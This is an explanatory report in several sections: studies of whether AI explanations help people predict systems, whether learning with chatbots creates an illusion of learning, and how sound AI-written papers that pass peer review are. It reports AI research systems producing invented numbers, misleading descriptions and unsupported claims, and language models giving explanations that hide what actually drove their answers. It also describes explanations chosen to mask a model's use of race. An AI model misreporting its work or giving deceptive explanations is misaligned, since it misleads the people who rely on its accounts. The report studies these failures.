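Researchers often test whether explanations help people understand an AI system by measuring simulatability, which is how well people can predict what the system will do. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two tests of this in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, a loan officer who knows that the bank's software rejected an applicant earning $30,000 might have to predict its decision if the applicant earned $50,000.

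Either test can make useless explanations look good if it is poorly designed. If the explanation contains the system's output, people can copy it. If the system is usually right, people can score well by answering the question themselves, without knowing anything about the system. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests that avoid these problems. People who always gave the correct answer, or assumed that a change to the input made no difference, could get no more than about half right. People first predicted the system's outputs without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again after seeing explanations.

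Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about two systems. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to classify people as earning more than $50,000 a year or not. One kind of explanation was LIME, a popular method that lists the features that mattered most to a decision and gives each a weight. The others showed a rule, a similar past case, a series of small changes that would reverse the decision, or a combination of methods.

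LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 20. Showing similar past cases raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. None of the other 18 comparisons was statistically significant, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the system's decision. These ratings did not predict whether a student got the next answer right. On movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range allows for a small relationship, but one too weak to help in choosing between explanations. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings, but their gains in accuracy, 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on the income data, could have been due to chance.

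An explanation can look reasonable and still fail. For example, the system rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. People then had to predict the system's rating of a version that began "A teary film" and had other words changed too. The explanation didn't help them because it covered only sentences containing "bittersweet".

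### Confidence before and after a test

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI explanations produce the illusion of explanatory depth that psychologists had found with zippers and can openers. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where an AI system predicted the risk that each borrower would default. They saw 16 loan requests in a table, with cells shaded red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. The shading came from Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the facts behind it.

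The experiment had 107 crowd workers, who worked alone, and 40 participants whom a moderator supervised by video. They rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Stage | Crowd workers | Supervised participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | not tested |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the system works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
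| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their scores | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The crowd workers got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right and the supervised participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The explanations had raised the crowd workers' ratings of their own understanding, but after seeing their scores they rated it lower than they had before any explanation.

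Writing an explanation clearly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, perhaps because the crowd workers spent much less time on the task. The final drop in ratings is weaker evidence of an illusion, since almost anyone who learns they got fewer than three of eight questions right will lower their rating. Chromik and colleagues also did not test anyone on the prediction questions without explanations, so we know that the explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but not whether they improved predictions.

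People may also read more into an explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the stated content of the explanations they found especially easy well, but they understood little about what those explanations left unspecified. For instance, a chart showing that income matters most doesn't show at what income the decision changes, and a reader may guess the threshold.

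### Predicting the system and using its advice

Most people who use an AI system can see its output, so they need to decide whether to follow it rather than predict it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations that do well in prediction experiments also do well in real decisions.

Participants looked at 24 photos of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its decisions with either photos of four meals it had treated as similar or a list of ingredients it had recognized. One group of 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. A separate group of 102 made the decision themselves, and most of them could see the AI's recommendation.

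People who predicted the AI's decisions were right 64% of the time whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Among people making their own decisions, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations didn't differ between the two. A developer who chose the explanation these users preferred would therefore have chosen the one with which they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

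Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists tiring to check and followed the AI instead. They did not test this directly, although people in the prediction experiment found the lists more demanding. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. But people would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI, so the explanations mostly helped them do as well as the AI and no better.

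### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation can raise trust without containing any information. Malin Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that people trusted a system about as much when its explanations were empty as when they were real. The idea for the study came from Ellen Langer's copier experiment, in which an empty reason for a small request worked about as well as a real one.

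That result makes other findings about trust harder to interpret. In the meal experiment, trust in the AI averaged 3.17 out of 5 when it gave only recommendations and 3.56 when it also gave explanations. The experiment had no third group that got empty explanations, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the content. Explanations don't always raise trust, though. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment with a system that guessed people's ages from photos, where highlighting the parts of the image that mattered made no difference to trust.

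Explanations can also hide what a model uses. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani pointed out that several explanations may match a model's decisions almost equally well. If a model uses race, for instance, an explanation based on postal code might account for nearly all of its decisions. Someone who wants the model to look acceptable can choose the explanation that leaves out race. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones. A company could unintentionally mislead its clients by trying several explanation methods and keeping the one they found most reassuring.

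### Data scientists and heat maps

Experts can also trust explanations too readily. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists and machine learning engineers using interpretability tools, which show how a model reaches its outputs. According to Chromik and colleagues, these specialists took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Still, experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies.

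Some tools produce charts that depend very little on the model. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colors the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods for making these maps by replacing a network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones. This erases what the network learned, so its heat maps should change completely. The maps from some popular methods barely changed, though others changed as they should.

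A map that survives this check may mostly be tracing the outlines of objects. It can still look convincing, because a person deciding whether a photo shows a bird would also look at the bird. Adebayo's check needs no human judges, who probably would not have found the fault by looking at the maps one at a time. But a map can pass the check without being useful. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* also describes a study in which highlighting image regions did not help people predict a system's answers to questions about pictures.

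### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary prose, and a reader may use the explanation to predict how the model will answer other questions. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and a BLT contains pork. A reader would expect a similar answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

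For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. People judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers compared the implied answers with the model's actual answers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions the model answered as people expected}}{\text{questions to which the explanation implied an answer}}$$

On yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. However, nobody made predictions without the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

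People also rated how factually correct and logical the explanations were, and these ratings were almost unrelated to precision (a correlation of 0.012). Different people's ratings of the same explanation had a correlation of 0.39, so the ratings weren't just noise. Chen and colleagues compared only four explanations per question and tested each on at most ten related questions, so they could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. They concluded that training on human approval may not make explanations more useful for predicting a model, but they did not test this by training one.

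In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations left the volunteers much more confident but only slightly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time. Hong and Roth describe the result as a benefit of explanations, which is true on average, but accuracy did not rise for every kind of altered question they tested.

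The strongest evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two facts. Other language models saw the first answer and predicted the second, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

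$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation would have removed a third of the errors. Every model's explanations helped, with normalized gains between 11% and 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop is some evidence that models have information about their own decisions that other models don't. But the replacement explanations kept about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it probably came from spelling out reasons that any capable model would give for that answer.

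Some explanations were also misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model being explained, all five predicting models got the answer wrong when they had the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men to save the four women.

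*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a later study, found that explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of five other models predict the Qwen models' behavior. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weaker predicting models but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues used short, structured descriptions in which only a few facts could matter, which probably makes a model's reasons easier to state.

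### Can language models stand in for people?

Replacing people with language models makes these experiments much cheaper. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. But in Hong and Roth's study, a language model matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. The models in that study also seemed to overstate the benefit of explanations, which raised accuracy by an average of about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one, compared with 2 points for people.

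Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can predict a system's outputs well while hardly using the explanations. The systems sorted texts into categories, for example by guessing a person's occupation from a short biography. The researchers chose texts on which the system was wrong half the time, so a model that always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several sets of texts, models scored above 70% knowing only the task and the category names, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the system. Explanations added little, except when the categories were hard to tell apart, like anger and annoyance.

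Hiding category names behind labels such as "Class_0" should force a model to use the explanation. But when Poché and colleagues wrote an explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for, it beat every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the system decides. An automated score can therefore be low for a useful explanation and high for a useless one. The comparison by Mayne and colleagues avoids part of this problem by counting only what the explanation adds, but it still measures what language models learn from an explanation, not what people learn.

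### When explanations help

Hong and Roth's volunteers wrote down the reasons for their predictions, which show when explanations helped. They did best when an explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. For example, one volunteer worked out how GPT-4 would answer a related question from an explanation that mentioned programs providing free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. Explanations added little when the altered question was nearly the same as the original, since people could already predict the answer. Explanations could also mislead, as when a volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the explanation didn't establish that.

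Explanations can also help people catch mistakes if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. In the meal experiment, the AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the photo with the supposedly similar meals could see the mistake without estimating the fat content. In a 2023 study of AI help with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. Explanations made little difference on easier mazes, where people could check the answer without much trouble.

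For many decisions, an explanation doesn't help people check whether the AI is right. Reading that a borrower's credit history raised the predicted risk by seven points doesn't help a lender find out whether the borrower will repay. A quotation from a long document is easier to check, but finding the words there doesn't establish that they support the answer. People can also catch a mistake without understanding the system. Someone who traces a path through a maze can confirm that it reaches the exit without knowing how the program found it or which mazes the program will get wrong.

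## Do people learn as much from AI answers as they think?

People often learn less from an AI answer than from doing the work themselves, but they sometimes notice. In one large trial, students who had practiced math with a chatbot did worse on the exam without realizing it. In other experiments, people who had used a chatbot both learned less and felt they had learned less than people who hadn't.

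Researchers can measure how well people perform with AI help, how well they perform once the help is gone, and how much they feel they have learned. Performing well with help doesn't show that people learned. An illusion of learning is a mismatch between how much people feel they have learned and how well they perform without help, so only studies that measure both can test for it directly.

### Searching, reading and watching

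People misjudged what they had learned from machines before chatbots existed. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that searching the internet raised people's ratings of their own knowledge. Some participants searched for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, and the searchers rated themselves higher. The researchers concluded that people mistake information they can find online for their own knowledge.

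Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who had searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who had read the same explanations without searching, so reading alone can't account for the higher ratings. The experiments didn't test how well people could actually explain, so they don't show how accurate either group's ratings were.

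Easy texts can also make people more confident. Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, had lay people read science articles written either for the public or for experts. After the easier articles, readers agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their judgments, and were more willing to judge without an expert's advice. Some of that confidence may be justified, since people presumably understand easy articles better. But popular articles often leave out complications that an expert would consider, so their readers can't take them into account.

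In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) measured both how much people felt they had learned from a video and how well they did on a test. They randomly assigned 149 first-year trainee teachers to watch one of two videos about force, each a little over two minutes long, with the same animations and narrator. The correct video explained that a golf ball stops because of friction, while the other explained that it stops when its stored force runs out, a misconception many students also have about thrown balls.

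| | Wrong video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct answers, before → after (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Score for answers fitting the misconception, before → after (0 to 1) | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.35 |
| Belief that they had understood (1 is strongest, 5 is weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

The students who watched the video that taught the misconception learned it, and were about as confident as the other group that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to be more confident, because the misconception fits everyday experience, but the difference was not significant. Their scale for belief in understanding also included questions about the quality of the video, so it did not measure only how well students thought they had understood.

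Viewers' ratings may not help people spot such videos either. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a German YouTube video introducing force that wrongly suggests objects can store it. By June 2021, the video had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

### Math practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a GPT-4 program, either GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving away the full solution.

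According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the students who had practiced without it, while the GPT Tutor group did about the same as them. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting answers from it during practice and learning less as a result.

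The researchers also surveyed the students about how much they had learned and how well they had done on the exam. Students with GPT Base had learned less but did not think so. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but they hadn't. Both groups had got many practice problems right and may have taken this as a sign that they could solve such problems alone.

### Programmers learning a new library

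Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, got a different result for how much people felt they had learned. They worked with Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

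The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which probably gave them useful practice. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members completed both programs, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI.

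Programmers without AI also rated their own learning higher, although the AI group found the programs easier to write. The two groups' ratings were in the right order, but a rating from 1 to 7 can't show whether people overestimated their quiz scores.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions only reduced this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments that don't check for AI use may be testing people who are still using it.

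### Summaries and web searches

In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants used one of the two to learn about a topic for as long as they liked, then wrote advice about it.

Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that people who learned about a topic from a chatbot felt they had learned less than people who used web search. They also put less effort into writing advice on the topic, and their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. These differences remained when the researchers gave both groups the same facts, so they weren't only due to the chatbot leaving things out. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*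 (2025) reports that in one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic rated the chatbot users' advice as less helpful and less trustworthy.

These experiments measured how much participants felt they had learned. They also measured something close to tested learning, because participants had to explain what they knew in their own words. But participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so some of the difference may reflect effort rather than understanding. Readers' ratings are also judgments of how helpful the advice seemed, so the finding that the advice contained fewer facts is better evidence.

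Melumad also reports that people were not motivated to follow the links a chatbot gave along with its summary. This is some of the more direct evidence for Nguyen's idea that people stop inquiring when something seems clear. But the chatbot users felt they had learned less, so they may have stopped because they had enough for the task, not because they thought they understood.

### Predicting one's own score

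The experiment that most directly tested for an illusion of comprehension did not find one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their scores on a six-question final test, and people in every condition underestimated their scores. Those who had practiced without AI got 0.93 more questions right than they had predicted, and those who had practiced with an ordinary AI assistant got 0.53 more. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

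This is evidence against the claim that learning with AI generally makes people overconfident. It doesn't contradict the Turkish trial, because the difference between groups was in the direction expected from an illusion of comprehension, though it was small and could be due to chance. With only six questions, there was also little room for large errors in prediction.

Studies may disagree partly because people can judge their own contribution more easily in some uses of AI than in others. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary knows they did little work, and may reasonably infer that they learned little. Students who solve a series of problems with a chatbot's help may find it harder to tell how much of the success was theirs. No one has tested this explanation by varying how successful people feel during practice.

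### Scores earned with help

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*) found that people greatly overestimated their scores while using ChatGPT, rather than how much they had learned. The 246 participants worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged 12.98 correct answers but thought they had solved 16.50, about three and a half too many. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without help averaged 9.45.

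A second experiment with 452 people, which had its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate estimates, showed the same pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, which left them little chance to notice its mistakes.

The researchers did not test participants without ChatGPT afterward, so they measured self-assessment and aided performance but not learning. Participants may have overestimated their scores mainly because they overestimated ChatGPT. In the first experiment, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would solve 17.74 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65. People who trust the chatbot that much will expect a high score for answers they got with its help. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI judged their scores slightly less accurately.

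### Working before seeing the answer

AI help can also improve scores on later tests. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors and no help on algebra and statistics problems, in an experiment with 274 people. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. Its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better. The experiment measured learning only by test, not how much people thought they had learned.

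In 2025, Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues reported a test of an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course. They had instructed the tutor to reveal one step at a time and not give away full solutions. The 194 students learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class built around solving problems, and took tests before and after each lesson. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Withholding full solutions can't explain all of that difference, because the tutor also let students work at their own pace and get individual feedback.

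Helpful designs differ most clearly from harmful ones in making learners produce something themselves before they see the answer. GPT Base would solve the problem, while GPT Tutor left part of the work to the student. Producing an answer is practice for a test that requires the same thing. It can also show learners what they don't know, just as trying to explain how a zipper works can.

The evidence for this rule is only suggestive. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem, so its advantage over GPT Base may have come partly from accuracy. It only avoided the harm, since students who used it did no better on the exam than students without AI.

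Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings also complicate the rule. They sorted the programmers who used AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
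| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers who wrote their own code and asked the assistant only about concepts did well, as the rule predicts. But the two highest scorers saw the finished code first and then worked to understand it, while those who had the assistant fix their own code did worst. Perhaps the order matters less than whether learners do the thinking themselves at some point. Two people are too few to settle this, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

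A better model may not solve the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, or between shorter and longer periods of use. These comparisons could have missed modest differences, and they don't cover newer models.

Learners may also dislike the designs that teach them most. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard compared physics students who attempted problems before seeing the solutions with students who heard a polished lecture on the same material. The first group scored higher on a test but felt it had learned less. Students could therefore rate the worse of two tutors higher. This doesn't always happen, since the Turkish students thought GPT Tutor had helped them even though it held back the answers.

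Finished work may also not show whether programmers use AI to add to their practice or to replace it, since both kinds can submit the same code on a site where anyone can use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entrants in two contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the supervised contests admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and screening out those who use it to replace practice. The study is observational, so better programmers may simply use AI differently.

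## How sound are the AI-written papers that pass peer review?

The best-documented AI-written paper to pass peer review had serious flaws that its reviewers didn't mention, and people had picked it from a larger set of the system's papers. Reviewers who could inspect the code and logs behind another system's papers rated few of them good enough to accept. A paper can be accepted because a few reviewers thought the manuscript met the venue's standard, even if its experiments don't support its conclusions. Its acceptance also doesn't show how many weaker papers the same system wrote.

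### The AI Scientist at a workshop

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers built The AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas in machine learning, writes and runs code to test them, and writes up the results as a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes how the team tested the system's papers on human reviewers. With the organizers' consent, they submitted three to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's theme was ideas in deep learning that had not worked as expected.

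The reviewers assessed 43 papers, knowing that AI had written some of them but not which ones. One of the three AI-written papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. Sakana AI had decided beforehand to withdraw any paper that did well, so the organizers never made a final decision, but they said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (Sakana AI, 2025) more cautiously noted that the organizers could, in theory, still have rejected it. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

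According to the technical report *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the system produced about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the researchers asked for practical topics such as farming and public health. The researchers picked three of these ideas, had the system write several versions of a paper on each, and submitted the best one for each idea.

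Nobody edited the papers, and as Lu and colleagues point out, the system would have written the same three without any filtering, along with many others. But the filtering affects what we can conclude from the acceptance. The team wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, not how often it would. If each submission had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would still be accepted about two times in three.

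The team chose which papers to submit partly by appearance, but they also checked, among other things, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. The submitted papers were therefore probably both sounder and better presented than the system's usual output.

### Inside the accepted paper

The accepted paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who can add and multiply can work out 3 + 2 × 5 without having seen it before. The system trained neural networks on arithmetic expressions, with a penalty for large changes in their internal representations from one symbol to the next. It reported that the penalty didn't help and sometimes made things worse.

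The workshop reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result. They asked for a better reason to expect the penalty to work, and for tests on other tasks and kinds of network. Yamada and colleagues then reviewed the paper themselves, read its code, and found several further problems:

- The training and test data overlapped by about 57%.
- The description of the penalty was misleading. Readers could think it applied to the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence, when it applied to the numbers representing each input symbol.
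- One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another graph contradicted the paper's claim about which network did better.
- A reported accuracy of 100% came mainly from the task being easy, and fell when the researchers made it harder.
- The paper credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook when its inventors had published it in 1997.

The overlap is the most serious of these. A test of generalization needs new examples, because a network can get repeated ones right by memorizing them. If the penalty did help with new examples, the repeated ones could have hidden the benefit.

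The misleading description affected at least one reviewer. The technical report reprints two of the three reviews, and in one of them the reviewer wrote that the penalty applied to the hidden state, the misreading that Yamada and colleagues had worried about. This reviewer gave the paper a 7, its highest score, and was fairly confident in the judgment. The other gave it a 6 and chose a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

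Yamada and colleagues still called the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop. That seems generous, because the overlap casts doubt on its main comparison. They also concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They had an interest in the system's success, so their list of flaws is more convincing than their overall verdict.

### An audit of the earlier system

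Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, examined the system's first version without filtering its output. That version needed people to write a starting program and suggest a few ideas. A computer science student set it up to study recommendation software that uses less energy. The researchers supplied two ideas and the system added ten.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. At least one paper still had a section that read "Conclusions Here". The system searched the literature and labeled all 12 ideas as novel, although some were already well known.

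One experiment was supposed to test a way of saving energy by evaluating a model on fewer parts of the data than the standard method. The program should have tried two, three, four and five parts, but it always used two and never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The resulting paper made the shortcut look more accurate than the full evaluation, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible, since the shortcut can only save energy. In another experiment, training time fell from 116 seconds to 115 and memory use rose, but the paper presented this as an improvement in energy efficiency.

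Beel and colleagues tested the system with one small dataset and one starting program, and its models are now old. They thought reputable conferences would probably reject the papers, but that an instructor who didn't look at the code might pass them as student work. Each paper cost about $6 in language model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work, so a developer could afford to generate many and submit only the best.

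### Later acceptances

Two other companies reported acceptances in 2025. Intology said that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The main proceedings have a higher standard than a workshop, but people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The claim rests on Intology's own account, and acceptance alone can't show that the paper was sound.

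R&D World reported that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a full-length paper by Carl, an AI system from Autoscience. Autoscience's founder said peer review "builds credibility" for automated researchers. But acceptance doesn't always mean reviewers approved. Sakana AI described another group whose partly AI-written papers got into a track for very short papers even though reviewers, on average, recommended rejecting them. Sakana was comparing this work with its own, so it had a reason to stress the difference.

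*FARS*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) at the company Analemma, gives a better idea of what such a system usually produces, because the company published every paper the system wrote. It wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews covering 140 of them. Unlike ordinary reviewers, they had the code, logs and raw results, and were instructed to check each paper's claims against these. They rated each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the acceptance threshold, and noted any integrity problems, such as invented results or citations.

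| Overall rating | Share of reviews | Of these, reviews reporting an integrity problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |

No reviewer gave more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Sixteen papers did, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or more reviewers, only two averaged 6. The number of papers that "pass" therefore depends heavily on how many reviewers have to agree.

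The reviewers also scored the papers out of 4, with averages of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution to knowledge. This fits the idea that a system can produce a paper that looks good more easily than one that is sound. The evidence is weak, though, because nobody scored human-written papers the same way, and reviewers may mark presentation more leniently. The company also recruited the reviewers and told them not to penalize short papers or negative results, so an independent conference might have been harsher.

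*MLReplicate* (2026) reports similarly low scores for 37 papers by several automated research systems. No system averaged more than 2 out of 4. AI reviewers gave those scores, though human experts evaluated the research afterward.

### When the reviewers know the question

Kirgis and colleagues avoided relying on reviewers who don't know a subject well enough to spot mistakes. They found two teams that had just submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026, another leading machine learning conference, and had not yet made them public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave the agent each team's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and access to computing hardware for experiments. Members of the original teams, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

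The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect when a model receives data that differ from the data it was prepared for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's results were real but didn't support such a broad conclusion.

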